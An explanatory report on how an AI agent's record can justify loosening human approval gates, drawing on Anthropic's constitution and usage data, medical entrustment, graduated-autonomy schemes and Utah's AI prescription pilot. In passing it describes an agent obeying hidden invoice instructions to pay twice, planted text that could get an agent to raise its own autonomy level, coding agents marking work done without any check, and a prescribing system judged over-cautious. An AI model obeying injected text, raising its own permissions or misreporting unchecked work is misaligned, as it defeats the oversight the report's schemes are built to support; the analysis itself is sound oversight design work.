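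Impressions are also often too favourable, because people judge an agent by the errors they notice. Anthropic's testers caught about one dangerous command in seven. A user who catches mistakes at that rate and never learns of the rest will think the agent makes a seventh as many as it does. A written record has the same flaw if it contains only that user's approvals and refusals. As *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out, a careful approval looks identical in such a record to one given without checking. The record therefore also needs to include errors discovered later, such as a missing payment that a supplier complains about.

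Tests before deployment also provide evidence, but they measure what an agent can do in a controlled setting. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of millions of interactions between people and agents, argues that such tests can't show how people use an agent in real work. A company's own invoices and suppliers will also differ from the test cases.

Finally, relaxing a gate in small steps limits the cost of a wrong decision. Suppose the company lets the agent make 200 payments a month of up to $50 each with only a notice. Even if every payment went wrong, the company would lose at most $10,000 a month. With a limit of $5,000 per payment, it could lose $1 million. But small steps help only if errors surface before the next step. If the company finds duplicate payments only when it reconciles its accounts each month, it shouldn't raise the limit every week.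 *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (2026) would also require a human authority to approve and document each increase in autonomy.

All these arguments concern how often the agent is wrong. Its record shows much less about how much harm an error could do or whether anyone could undo it. For example, a mistaken $40,000 payment is just as hard to recover if the agent has a perfect record on $40 refunds.

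### Anthropic's argument for safety first

Another of Anthropic's reasons for starting with close oversight is that people can't yet verify whether a model has good values. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which Anthropic uses to train its general-access models, warns that imperfect training could give a model mistaken beliefs or flawed values without the model knowing. It therefore asks Claude to prioritize "broad safety" over its other values, including ethics. Broad safety mainly means not undermining people's ability to oversee, correct or stop the model. Claude may still object to an instruction or refuse to take part in something it finds abhorrent.

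The argument compares four cases:

| | The model supports oversight | The model doesn't support oversight |
|---|---|---|
| **Its values are good** | People lose very little | People may well avoid a catastrophe, but only by luck |
| **Its values are bad** | People can avert a disaster | The result could be catastrophic |

Since nobody can tell whether a model is trustworthy, Anthropic prefers restrictions that avoid disaster in either case. It accepts that a trustworthy model may face restrictions the company would regret if it could verify the model's values.

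The argument also depends on good models rarely causing a catastrophe by deferring to people, and on the people in charge using their control well. Anthropic acknowledges that the people in charge might not. A fully obedient AI would be only as safe as the people giving it orders, so Anthropic asks in its constitution for less than full obedience.

In the constitution, Anthropic commits to "aim to give Claude more autonomy as trust increases". AI systems would gain autonomy step by step, and how far it extends would depend on the type of situation and the level of risk. The constitution also says that people usually trust someone's judgment to the extent that they have insight into that person's intentions and abilities, through direct checks, a track record or both. But it sets no threshold or timetable, and it doesn't say how Anthropic would measure trust.

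The constitution describes two routes to trust, a track record and research that lets people examine a model more directly. Anthropic expects its safety requirements to become less restrictive as that research matures. This research matters because thousands of correct payments are good evidence that an agent can make payments, but much weaker evidence of its values.

The constitution also doesn't specify which actions need approval. An agent could work for hours without a permission prompt and still be broadly safe in Anthropic's sense, as long as it stayed within its limits and didn't resist when someone stopped it.

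### How trainee doctors earn independence

Medical training offers a precedent for giving more freedom one task at a time. Since 2005, medical educators have used the idea of an entrustable professional activity (EPA), a piece of professional work that a supervisor can hand over once a trainee is ready. Taking a patient's history is an example. *Defining activities in neurovascular microsurgery training* explains that competencies describe a person, while EPAs describe the work. It gives the most common scale of supervision, which has five levels. Agents have rough equivalents for most of them:

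| Level | What the trainee may do | Closest equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Watch, but not do the task | Block |
| 2 | Do the task under direct supervision | Confirm |
| 3 | Do the task with a supervisor quickly available on request | The agent acts, and asks when unsure |
| 4 | Do the task with supervision from a distance or afterwards | Notify |
| 5 | Supervise more junior trainees | An automated reviewer |

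The same trainee can be at level 4 for one task and level 2 for another, and how closely they are supervised can also depend on the patient. *Applying occupational and organizational psychology theory to entrustment decision-making about trainees* gives the example of a senior medical student taking the history of a 29-year-old woman with a cough. The supervisor might be content to hear the student's account afterwards, but might want to be in the room if the patient were a 49-year-old man who also had chest pain.

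Level 3 works only if the trainee knows when to ask for help. According to *AAPM WGEPA Report 437*, a guide to training medical physicists, supervisors consider this as well as skill, along with whether trainees present results honestly and admit mistakes. Designers would want to know the same things about an agent. In Anthropic's usage study, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. That is encouraging, but the company cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

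*Subjectivity in Entrustment Decision-Making in the Clinical Workplace* (Kleijer, Pool and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of decision. A supervisor makes an ad hoc decision, such as whether to leave a trainee alone with a patient, for the moment and can decide differently tomorrow. A summative decision is more like a licence for one activity, and is typically made by a team using many observations from different people.

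Approving one command is like an ad hoc decision, while clicking "always allow" is closer to a summative one. But a user can click it alone, in a second, after seeing a single example. The permission also rarely expires, whereas *Development of entrustable professional activities for family medicine in South Africa* gives each entrustment an expiry date because skills can lapse.

Kleijer and colleagues report that in medical training, differences between supervisors explain much of the variation in workplace scores, often more than differences between trainees do. They regard some of this variation as legitimate expert judgment and some as bias. An agent's approval rate could vary just as much between a strict manager and a lenient one, so its record should show who judged each action.

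### Where the comparison fails

Researchers have started to apply entrustment to AI. In *Entrustment and EPAs for Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Gin, O’Sullivan and colleagues propose using it to guide the use of AI tools in training health professionals. In *Generative Language Models in Medical Education*, Patil, Karabacak and colleagues (2026) rank the jobs an AI tool might do in a medical school by how much harm an unreviewed error would cause. Summarising low-stakes material is near the bottom of their scale, and helping a committee judge a student's progress is at the top. They rule out letting AI decide on admissions or grades by itself.

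Patil and colleagues also explain where the comparison with a trainee breaks down:

- **Learning.** Trainees learn from being corrected, but an AI system doesn't learn from a supervisor's correction in this way. Someone may have to add the correction to the agent's instructions and then check that the agent follows it.
- **Accountability.** Trainees are morally accountable for what they do. An AI system isn't, so a person has to answer for the permissions it receives.
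- **Stability.** An AI system can get worse without warning when its developer updates the model. Patil and colleagues recommend recording the model, date and settings for each use, and checking performance again over time.

Trainees also need freedom to learn. *Supervised workplace learning in postgraduate training* found that supervisors who micromanage leave trainees poorly prepared for independent practice, while those who supervise too little make care unsafe. An agent doesn't need a lighter gate to develop, so a company can keep a strict one indefinitely if the time saved by loosening it isn't worth the risk.

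Scale is another difference. A trainee's bad habit affects that trainee's patients, but a flaw in a model can affect every copy of the agent at once. But an agent is easier to study, because a company can log all its actions, give it the same request many times and ask several reviewers to judge the results. Its record can therefore contain far more evidence than a trainee's, though it goes out of date when the model changes.

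### How users already loosen oversight

Many users give agents more freedom over time without any formal scheme. Anthropic's study found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between Claude starting and stopping), compared with 5% for new users with around 10 sessions.

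Anthropic thinks the gradual rise in auto-approval suggests "a steady accumulation of trust". It sees the interruptions as a sign that experienced users watch the work and step in when necessary, instead of approving each action.

Other explanations are possible. Claude Code's default settings at the time required approval for every action, so some people may have taken a while to change them. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. People who dislike prompts may be more likely to keep using the product once they have turned them off. If 20% of newcomers always used auto-approval and were 2.7 times as likely as the rest to reach 750 sessions, the share using it would be 40% by that point without anyone changing their behaviour.

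People also interrupt for reasons other than preventing harm. They most often did so to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%).

The longest stretches of unattended work grew too. In late September 2025, one turn in a thousand lasted at least about 25 minutes. By early January 2026, that threshold had risen to over 45 minutes, although the typical turn still took about 45 seconds. The increase was smooth across model releases, which suggests that better models weren't the only cause.

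By June 2026, many users had given Claude Code broad permissions. Anthropic reports that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt. It says 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules for programs such as Python that can run almost any code. If both figures are shares of all active users, as they seem to be, nearly everyone who had written a rule had written a very broad one. The share of users with such rules was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. These rules were in addition to the quarter of interactive sessions that started with permission checks off.

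These figures predate auto mode becoming the default, which gives new users lighter oversight before they have any experience with the agent. This lighter oversight is based on Anthropic's tests of the product rather than a record from the users' own work.

### Trust or habit?

Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable a system is. The idea is closely associated with Lee and See (2004), and *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) cites their work on appropriate reliance on automation. If users' trust in agents is calibrated, we would expect them to give an agent more freedom in the kinds of work it does well and to take some back after it makes mistakes. If approval is only a habit, we would expect it to grow with use regardless of the results.

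Some evidence is consistent with calibrated trust. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks attempted by Anthropic staff doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. People may have intervened less because the agent needed less help. But these users worked for the company that makes Claude Code, and Claude judged whether the tasks had succeeded.

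People who know their subject also delegate more. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), each prompt from an expert led to about 12 actions by Claude, compared with five for a novice. Novices' sessions ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or above. This suggests that people who delegate most are often well placed to direct and check the work. However, Claude rated users' expertise from the same transcripts, based partly on how precisely they gave directions and whether they corrected Claude. The study also compares users by expertise, so it can't show whether they adjust their trust when the agent's reliability changes.

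Other evidence points towards habit, such as the fall in testers' catch rate over a session.

Human involvement also seems to fall as work gets harder. Among agents built on Anthropic's models by outside developers, Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex. Involvement might be expected to rise if people matched their oversight to the risk of error, although approving every step of a long task is impractical and more experienced users may take on the complex tasks. The figures are also Claude's estimates, and it sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

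Broad permission rules are the clearest sign of a mismatch between what an agent has done and what it is allowed to do. Suppose a developer has watched an agent run 200 Python test scripts without trouble and then allows every command that starts with "python". The record supports letting the agent run more test scripts, but the rule also lets it run a script that deletes a customer database, which it may never have done before.

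Coding may also suit this kind of trust unusually well. Anthropic notes that people can test software before releasing it, whereas checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take a lot of effort. A developer who stops reading prompts may still discover an agent's mistake when a test fails, while an accounts manager who stops reading them may not discover one until a supplier calls about it.

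Users also need to know how reliable their own checking is. *From authoring to editing*, a framework for trainee doctors who use AI to write clinical notes, recommends that trainees rate how thoroughly they checked a note, then compare that rating with how many of its errors they caught. A manager who approves an agent's payment requests could do the same, with errors planted in some of the requests, before deciding how much to trust the agent's approval record.

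## How can a track record be turned into permission?

An agent's owner needs a rule for setting a gate from a record such as the accounts agent's 12 wrong payments in 2,000. The rule should specify what the trust applies to, what counts as evidence, how good the evidence must be, who may promote the agent, what demotes it, and what resets its record.

Several groups published such rules in 2026. Most are designs that nobody has yet tried on a working agent.

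### What a rule has to settle

The simplest schemes assign trust to the agent as a whole. AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* scores each agent out of 100 on its last 50 actions and uses the score to place it in one of four tiers. An accounts agent could then earn the right to make payments by filing invoices well. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) avoids this by scoring each agent separately in each domain, so an agent trusted in coding starts with a neutral score on its first medical task. Agent Control Plane's *Trust Gate*, a guide to an open-source gateway, gives the agent one trust level but lets operators cap it for each resource, so they can keep requiring approval for a sensitive system however well the agent does elsewhere.

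An agent can start building a record before it has any permissions. In shadow mode, the software records what the agent would have done without carrying it out, and people compare that with their own decisions. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) recommends measuring how often the agent and people agree, how often people override the agent, and how often it declines to act, and checking whether its results hold up across shifts and teams. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026) suggests that the first action an agent takes alone should be frequent, reversible and easy to test automatically. Frequent actions also build a record faster.

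Combining the evidence into one number can hide a serious weakness. AWS gives safety 20% of the score and divides the rest among accuracy, consistency, compliance and efficiency. An agent with 40 out of 100 for safety and full marks for everything else would score 88, enough for the "trusted" tier. AWS therefore sets a separate minimum for safety that good marks elsewhere can't offset.

Few schemes publish thresholds. CHAP leaves them to the operator because they depend on the work, but the Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026) gives figures. A "junior" agent, which needs approval for every action, can become "senior" after four weeks if people accept more than 95% of its recommendations. A senior agent can become "principal" after eight weeks with more than 99% accuracy and no critical incidents. The framework sets no minimum number of recommendations, so a junior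 agent that made only 20 in four weeks could meet the 95% requirement if people accepted them all.

Schemes also differ on who may promote an agent. Agent Control Plane's software recalculates levels automatically from reviewers' verdicts. The Cloud Security Alliance wants the technical and business owners to approve every promotion, joined by the security team for senior agents and a risk committee for principal ones. Having a person decide is slower, but it prevents a run of reviewers' careless approvals from promoting an agent automatically.

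Demotion is usually faster than promotion and needs less evidence. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agents' skills, would promote a skill after repeated reliable use and demote it after a single safety violation. Agent Control Plane's sample settings, however, allow no demotion for the first 24 hours after a promotion. This prevents an agent from being promoted and immediately demoted, but it also protects the new permission when the agent has the least experience using it.

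A demotion must also apply to actions that are approved but not yet carried out. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, each approved action has a version number for the agent's authority when it was approved. If the agent's trading limit falls while an order is waiting, the version changes and the gateway refuses the order. The prototype did this correctly with a simulated broker.

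The same paper explains why a record can stop applying even if the agent hasn't changed. A trading agent's test results from a calm market stay accurate, but they don't justify letting it trade alone during a crash. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* would return an agent to shadow mode after a material change in the evidence, the interface or the operating conditions. Time can also weaken a record. In *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, an idle agent's score drifts towards a neutral 0.5 with a half-life of 30 days, so a score of 0.9 falls to 0.7 after one month and 0.6 after two.

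### The Digital Apprentice: promotion by correction rate

Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, keep a separate state machine for each of an agent's skills, meaning a set of states with fixed rules for moving between them. There are four:

- **Observe only.** The agent watches people work and produces nothing.
- **Sandbox.** It writes drafts, and a supervisor reviews all of them before they take effect.
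- **Draft.** It prepares outputs for use, and a person approves each one before it affects anything outside.
- **Autonomous.** It acts alone under automatic monitoring, and a person steps in only for exceptions.

To leave the first state, the agent needs only a person's authorisation after a period of watching. For later promotions, the software divides the skill's outputs into batches of equal size and calculates the correction rate *ρ*, the share of outputs in a batch that a person had to correct. It promotes the skill after batch *t* only if

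*ρ*ₜ < *ρ*ₜ₋₃ and *ρ*ₜ ≤ *τ* and *Q* and *H*.

The first condition requires the correction rate to be lower than it was three batches earlier, and the second requires it to be no higher than a limit, *τ*. *Q* means that enough outputs in the batch passed an automatic quality check, if the company has a validated one. *H* means that a person has recorded their authorisation, so the agent can't promote itself, however good its figures are.

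The software lowers a skill's level without authorisation when the skill's correction rate rises above a separate limit, or when the agent's work looks too different from what it has handled before. To regain the level, the skill must meet all the conditions again and receive a new authorisation.

Under this formula, an agent that needs no corrections from the start can never leave the sandbox, because promotion requires its correction rate to fall and a rate of zero can't. If an agent's true correction rate holds steady at 1%, its promotion depends on chance variation between batches. Requiring improvement makes sense for an agent that starts badly, but a company should drop the requirement once the rate is low.

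The correction rate also gives every mistake the same weight. With batches of 100 and a demotion limit of 5%, an agent could make one disastrous payment and keep its level, because its rate would be 1%.

Weber and Taneja acknowledge that a low correction rate can mean that the reviewer has stopped checking, and they recommend periodically planting errors to test for this. Yu and colleagues also suggest rotating reviewers and having someone else inspect long runs of approvals by one person. The problem gets worse after promotion to the autonomous state, where the correction rate can fall simply because people review fewer outputs.

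Weber and Taneja built a control system for the framework and tested its effect on the quality of answers. Each comparison used 40 to 60 prompts, with one language model writing the answers and another scoring them. The mean score rose from 0.717 out of 1 to 0.957 after the system organised an expert's working methods into a guide for the model. It fell to 0.930 on unfamiliar topics and returned to 0.957 when the system changed how it produced answers. The pilot measured writing quality on one set of material, and didn't test whether the promotion formula identifies reliable agents or whether demotion happens in time.

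### The Agentic Company OS: four levels for each skill

Spot checks can keep evidence coming in after a promotion. Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *The Agentic Company OS*, include them in their third level of four:

- **Shadow.** The agent drafts an action and never carries it out.
- **Assist.** A person approves each draft first.
- **Autonomous with sampled checks.** The agent acts, and a person checks a sample of the results.
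- **Full.** The agent acts freely, and people audit its work afterwards.

Each skill has its own level. On a single sales call, an agent could decide alone whether a customer is worth pursuing but only draft contract terms. Legal commitments, large refunds and hiring decisions stay under a person's control whatever the agent's levels.

The file that describes the skill records its level, which no language model may edit. Only a person can raise the level, but a fixed program can lower it after a severe regression. Version control keeps a signed record of each change. When the agent tries to act, ordinary code outside the model reads the level from a verified copy of the file. Agents in this design read and write shared files, so without these safeguards an attacker who planted text in one of them might persuade an agent to raise its own level.

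Larsen and Moghaddam specify who may change a skill's level of autonomy and where the software stores the setting. Except in the case of a severe regression, they don't specify what results should raise or lower it. They also propose judging a pilot mainly by how quickly the agent reaches full autonomy. They would check this against how often the agent regresses and how often people undo its work, but a team judged on speed still has a reason to promote the agent too early.

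This is a position paper. Its example of a customer file is invented, and nobody has run the experiment the paper specifies for testing the wider architecture. There are no results on the four levels.

### Soei: evidence that doesn't come from the agent

A record also needs a reliable way to tell whether a task succeeded. *Soei* (Khan and Kumar K S, 2026) counts a coding agent's statement that it has finished as verified only if an independent check, such as running the program or its tests, took place after the agent's last edit.

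Researchers built a prototype that reads the logs of coding agents and ran it on 45 real sessions from one developer's computer at Intel, recorded between April and October 2026. The agent edited code in 893 stretches of work between one human prompt and the next. An estimated 23.4% of these stretches ended with no independent check after the last edit (95% confidence interval 17% to 36%). Of the 322 items that the agent ticked off its to-do list after editing, 186 (58%) had no check between the edit and the tick.

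A track record that relied on the agent's own ticks would have counted those 186 unchecked items as successes without any evidence. Some of that work may be correct, and the developer may have tested some of it elsewhere. The prototype's figures are also too favorable in one respect, because it detects that a check ran but not whether the code passed.

On this basis, Khan and Kumar K S propose five levels for each class of task. The agent first suggests code, then edits with approval, then edits without needing approval for each step, then works with other agents, and finally merges and deploys code unattended. Each level has its own evidence requirement. At the third level, every claim of completion must be verified or openly marked as unverified. The fourth would require at least 95% of these claims to be verified, compared with 42% in the sessions they studied.

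The agent loses a level automatically if a measure crosses its limit, either in real work or when the company reruns a fixed set of tasks after a change. For example, if a new model handed back more unchecked code than the old one, rerunning the tasks would reveal this before the new model got the old one's permissions.

This part of Soei doesn't exist yet. The prototype only observes, the fixed set of tasks hasn't been written, and no agent has gained or lost a level. The study usefully measures the problem in one developer's work, but the levels and targets are still proposals.

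### TRAP: quick to restrict, slow to restore

If the same threshold controls promotion and demotion, an agent with a score close to it can keep switching between tiers. AWS prevents this by leaving a gap between the two thresholds, which engineers call hysteresis. Its "trusted" tier covers scores from 71 to 90, but an agent has to reach 76 to enter and drops out at the 71-point floor. An agent whose score moves between 72 and 75 stays in the tier it already had.

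Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, study a rule called TRAP that also treats rises and falls differently. It calculates a readiness score from ratings of the agent's trust, its stability and the risk of the situation:

readiness = 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability − 0.2 × risk.

Each of six levels of authority covers a band of scores. At every time step, the software does the following:

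1. If readiness has dropped by more than 0.10 since the previous step, it immediately lowers the agent to the level that fits the new score.
2. Otherwise, if readiness is at least 0.05 above the top of the agent's current band, it counts one good reading. Three in a row raise the agent by one level.
3. In any other case, it leaves the level alone and sets the count of good readings back to zero.

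For example, level 3 covers scores from 0.50 up to 0.65. A rule with a single threshold at 0.65 would change the level at every step if the score alternated between 0.64 and 0.66. Under TRAP, the agent needs three consecutive readings of at least 0.70 to move up, so it stays at level 3. After a sharp drop, it also needs three good readings for each level it regains, so one lucky reading can't restore its authority.

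Shihab and colleagues tested TRAP on 100 simulated histories of 100 steps each. They didn't use a real agent, and the levels had no permissions attached. In each history, conditions suddenly got worse at step 40 and began to recover at step 60. TRAP restricted the agent at once, two steps sooner than a symmetric rule that needed three readings in either direction. TRAP changed level about 3.0 times per history and the symmetric rule about 3.5 times, so most of the steadiness seems to come from the gap and the three-reading requirement, which both rules have. The main benefit of the asymmetry was that it restricted the agent faster in an emergency.

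TRAP failed when the same decline was spread over 10 or 20 steps. It didn't lower the agent's level in any history, because no single drop was larger than 0.10. An agent at 0.72 could lose 0.05 at every step until it reached 0.22 and still have the authority it started with. Over the 20 steps of poor conditions, TRAP left the agent with too much authority for 18 steps when the decline took 10 steps and for 16 when it took 20. The symmetric rule did so for about 10. Shihab and colleagues suggest also restricting an agent whose score is too low, but they haven't tested this. Any real scheme should include it, since an agent's work can easily get worse gradually.

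*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) uses a score that avoids this weakness because every bad outcome lowers it. Each one removes 30% of the score, while a normal outcome closes 1% of the gap between the score and 1. Three bad outcomes in a row take an agent's score from 0.8 to 0.56, then 0.39, then 0.27. After the second, the agent loses the right to change anything, and after the third, it loses all its permissions. After a single bad outcome, it needs 79 normal ones to get back to 0.8.

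Across 23 combinations of settings, the agent lost all its permissions after 1 to 10 bad outcomes, and a legitimate request in each trial still went through. However, the system counts its own refusals as bad outcomes, so if a rule was wrong, three wrong refusals in a row could shut down an agent that had done nothing wrong.

### A scheme in production

*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes a system, already running, that repairs faults in the network behind Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Malik works for the team that runs that network. The system's agents move up through levels that range from giving advice to acting without human involvement. To be promoted, they must meet thresholds on five measures for a minimum period: successful repairs, repair time, unnecessary or wrong actions, automatic rollbacks, and how often people override them.

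If repairs to one kind of fault start failing too often, the agents lose authority for that kind and keep it for the others. If failures rise across all kinds of fault, the whole system can go back to only giving advice.

Malik reports that the agents resolve more than 90% of incidents in well-understood categories without help and act unnecessarily in fewer than 5% of cases, none of which affected customers. But the paper gives neither the thresholds nor the number of incidents, and it doesn't compare the system with one whose gates never change. The agents also work under strict limits on how many devices an action can affect, and the software automatically undoes failed repairs. Those protections could account for much of the safety record. The deployment shows that a large company can run a scheme like this, but not how much the promotions and demotions contribute.

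According to Google's *AI in SRE*, the company also starts its agents at levels where a person approves their actions, then moves them to higher levels. It assesses the risk of each action at the time as well, because taking a group of servers out of use may be safe on a quiet night and dangerous at peak hours, whatever the agent's record.

### How the levels compare with the four gates

The published levels correspond roughly to block, choose, confirm and notify:

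| Gate | Weber and Taneja | Larsen and Moghaddam | Khan and Kumar K S | Cloud Security Alliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | Observe only | Shadow | Suggests code | Intern |
| Choose | None | None | None | None |
| Confirm | Sandbox, draft | Assist | Edits with approval | Junior |
| Notify | None | Autonomous with sampled checks, in part | Edits without approval at each step | Senior |
| Lighter than notify | Autonomous | Full | Works with other agents, deploys unattended | Principal |

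TRAP isn't in the table because its six levels are abstract. Sampled checks only partly match "notify", since no one might look at the actions outside the sample.

The Digital Apprentice moves a skill directly from approval of every output to independent action, without a stage where the agent acts and then notifies people. That is a large step to base on a correction rate. A period in which the agent reports each action would let people see how it behaves without prior approval.

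None of the schemes has a choose gate, although one could supply useful evidence. If the agent ranks its options before showing them, the software can count how often the person picks the option the agent ranked first. The software should show the options in random order so that the ranking doesn't influence the person's choice.

### A worked example

The following rule for the accounts agent, with invented numbers, combines several of these ideas. It covers payments of up to $50 to suppliers the company has paid before, about 200 payments a month. Based on the earlier cost figures, and assuming a wrong payment can't be recovered, a notice costs less than a confirmation for payments of this size if fewer than 3.6% of them are wrong.

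1. The agent starts at confirm. Each wrong payment counts as an error, whether the manager refuses it or someone discovers it when reconciling the accounts at the end of the month.
2. After two consecutive months with at most 2 errors each and no severe error, the software suggests moving the agent to notify. The accounts manager decides, and the software logs the decision.
3. At notify, the fifth error in a month sends the agent back to confirm automatically. With 3 or 4 errors it keeps its level.
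4. After a severe error, the software moves the agent to block and cancels its queued payments. Severe errors include getting round a spending limit and obeying instructions hidden in a document. The agent returns to confirm when someone has fixed the cause and the manager agrees, and its count of good months starts again from zero.
5. A new model, new instructions or a new payment tool also returns the agent to confirm and resets the count. If the agent is at block, it stays there until it meets the conditions in step 4.

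Here is how the rule might work over nine months:

| Month | Gate at the start | Payments | Errors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confirm | 200 | 6 | Stays at confirm |
| 2 | Confirm | 200 | 2 | First good month |
| 3 | Confirm | 200 | 1 | Second good month; the manager approves notify |
| 4 | Notify | 200 | 3 | Stays at notify |
| 5 | Notify | 200 | 0 | Stays at notify |
| 6 | Notify | 60 | 1, severe | Moves to block at once |
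| 7 | Block | 0 | None | Staff fix the cause; the manager approves confirm |
| 8 | Confirm | 200 | 1 | First good month |
| 9 | Confirm | 200 | 2 | Second good month; the manager may approve notify |

In month 6, a supplier's invoice contains hidden instructions to pay it twice, and the agent follows them. The manager sees two notices for the same invoice and reports the error. The company loses only $45 but learns that an outsider can control the agent's payments. During month 7, staff make the payments themselves and change the invoice reader so that hidden text no longer reaches the agent.

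A simpler rule might set the gate to notify after any month with at most 2 errors and to confirm after any other month. It would have changed the gate after months 2, 4 and 5, while the rule above changed it once in that time. It would also have left the agent at notify after month 6, because that month's one error is within the limit.

At an error rate of 1%, confirming 200 payments a month costs about $130 more than sending notices, so this caution costs the company about $260 over months 8 and 9. That is a reasonable price for checking that the repair worked. The same thresholds would be far too loose for payments of $5,000, where a notice is cheaper than confirmation only if the agent gets fewer than about one in 2,800 wrong. Two good months cover only 400 payments, which is far too few to establish an error rate that low.

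## How long must a record be before a gate is relaxed?

Utah has specified in writing how many cases an AI system must handle before physicians stop checking its prescription renewals in advance. Technically, neither state nor federal law allows an AI program to handle prescriptions. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), Utah officials waived the state's rules for a pilot programme, and the US Food and Drug Administration has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene.

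One of the companies, Legion Health, renews maintenance drugs for conditions such as depression and anxiety. Its system can't start a new drug or change a dose, and it must pass the case to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania or a pregnancy. A summary from the Utah Department of Commerce describes three stages:

1. For the first 250 requests, a physician reviews the case before the prescription goes to a pharmacy. The system and the physicians must agree more than 98% of the time.
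2. For the next 1,000 requests, physicians review the cases afterwards. Agreement must be above 99%.
3. From then on, physicians review a random sample each month.

The first stage is a confirm gate. The second is closer to a notify gate, because someone reviews every renewal but may do so after the patient has taken the drug. In the third, most renewals are not reviewed.

### What Doctronic agreed to

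Utah's first pilot was with Doctronic, whose system renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, asthma and depression. In January 2026, Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reported that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. But in March, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), in *JAMA Health Forum*, said the review would cover the first 250 patients.

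The original terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft". For the first 250 patients, counted across all drugs, physicians review every decision before the prescription renewal goes out. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every decision after the renewal goes out. They then review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

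The state has since changed the first step. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now advances separately, once Doctronic has filled 250 prescriptions in that group. The contract's drug list has at least nine classes, including heart drugs, blood thinners and women's health. If the groups follow those classes, advancing the whole list would take at least 2,250 reviewed prescriptions.

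The sources also conflict over phase two. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will sample 10% of cases. The signed contract requires physicians to review every case, and an April 2026 letter from the state also describes a clinician's review soon after the prescription goes out. Unless the parties have changed this phase too, the 10% figure is wrong.

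Unlike Legion's terms, the Doctronic contract has no pass mark. It lists what the company must measure, including how often physicians agree with the system, but sets no minimum level of agreement. The state must approve the move to phase two, so officials will have to choose a standard after seeing the results. It is better to choose one before anyone knows whether the system will meet it.

### The first five months

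The state published Doctronic's first results in May 2026. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the main figures:

| What the system recommended | Share of cases | What the reviewing physician thought |
|---|---|---|
| Renew the prescription | 72% | 91% agreed; in the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as lab results |
| Pass the case to a physician | 28% | 69% agreed; in the other 31%, the physician thought the system was too cautious |

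When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case. At least one physician found renewal appropriate in 97% of the cases where it was recommended.

Doctronic would have failed Legion's 98% test with either figure, 91% or 97%. The 97% is the more generous count because a second physician reviewed only the cases the first had not approved, so the second review could raise the score but not lower it. A second physician might have objected to some of the 91% that the first approved, had they reviewed those cases too.

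Physicians agreed with about 85% of all the system's decisions, including escalations (0.72 × 91% + 0.28 × 69%). The renewals matter more for safety because a mistaken renewal can give a patient the wrong drug, while an unnecessary escalation takes some of the patient's time.

A disagreement isn't necessarily an error by the system. According to *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides the State of Utah prepared for its medical board, physicians agreed with the system about as often as they agreed with each other. If two physicians agree on only 91% of renewals, a physician in the system's place would almost certainly fail a test that requires 98% agreement. Legion's threshold may therefore be achievable only if its cases are more clear-cut, or if "agreement" means something looser, such as "I would not have objected".

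Some disagreements are also much worse than others. Doctronic rated the risk of each one on a published medical scale, and none was above "minor-to-moderate", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot. No one had reported a serious safety incident by then. But Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews, and the state has only begun an independent evaluation.

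Neither Fierce Healthcare nor TechTarget gives the number of cases, which Fierce Healthcare calls small. If physicians had reviewed 100 recommended renewals, 91% agreement would have a 95% confidence interval of about 84% to 95%.

### The medical board's objection

In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the pilot in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They complained that they had learned of the agreement only after the state made it, and argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision. A physician may need to adjust the dose, look for side effects or check that the drug still works.

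The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) said that a physician was reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the normal standard of care. It also said that officials could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks.

That is a good reason not to stop phase one, but it doesn't answer the objection to the later phases, in which prescriptions go out before any physician sees them. In its own letter, the American College of Physicians accepted that physicians were reviewing the current phase but objected to the eventual goal, arguing that agreement rates alone don't establish that the system is safe to work independently.

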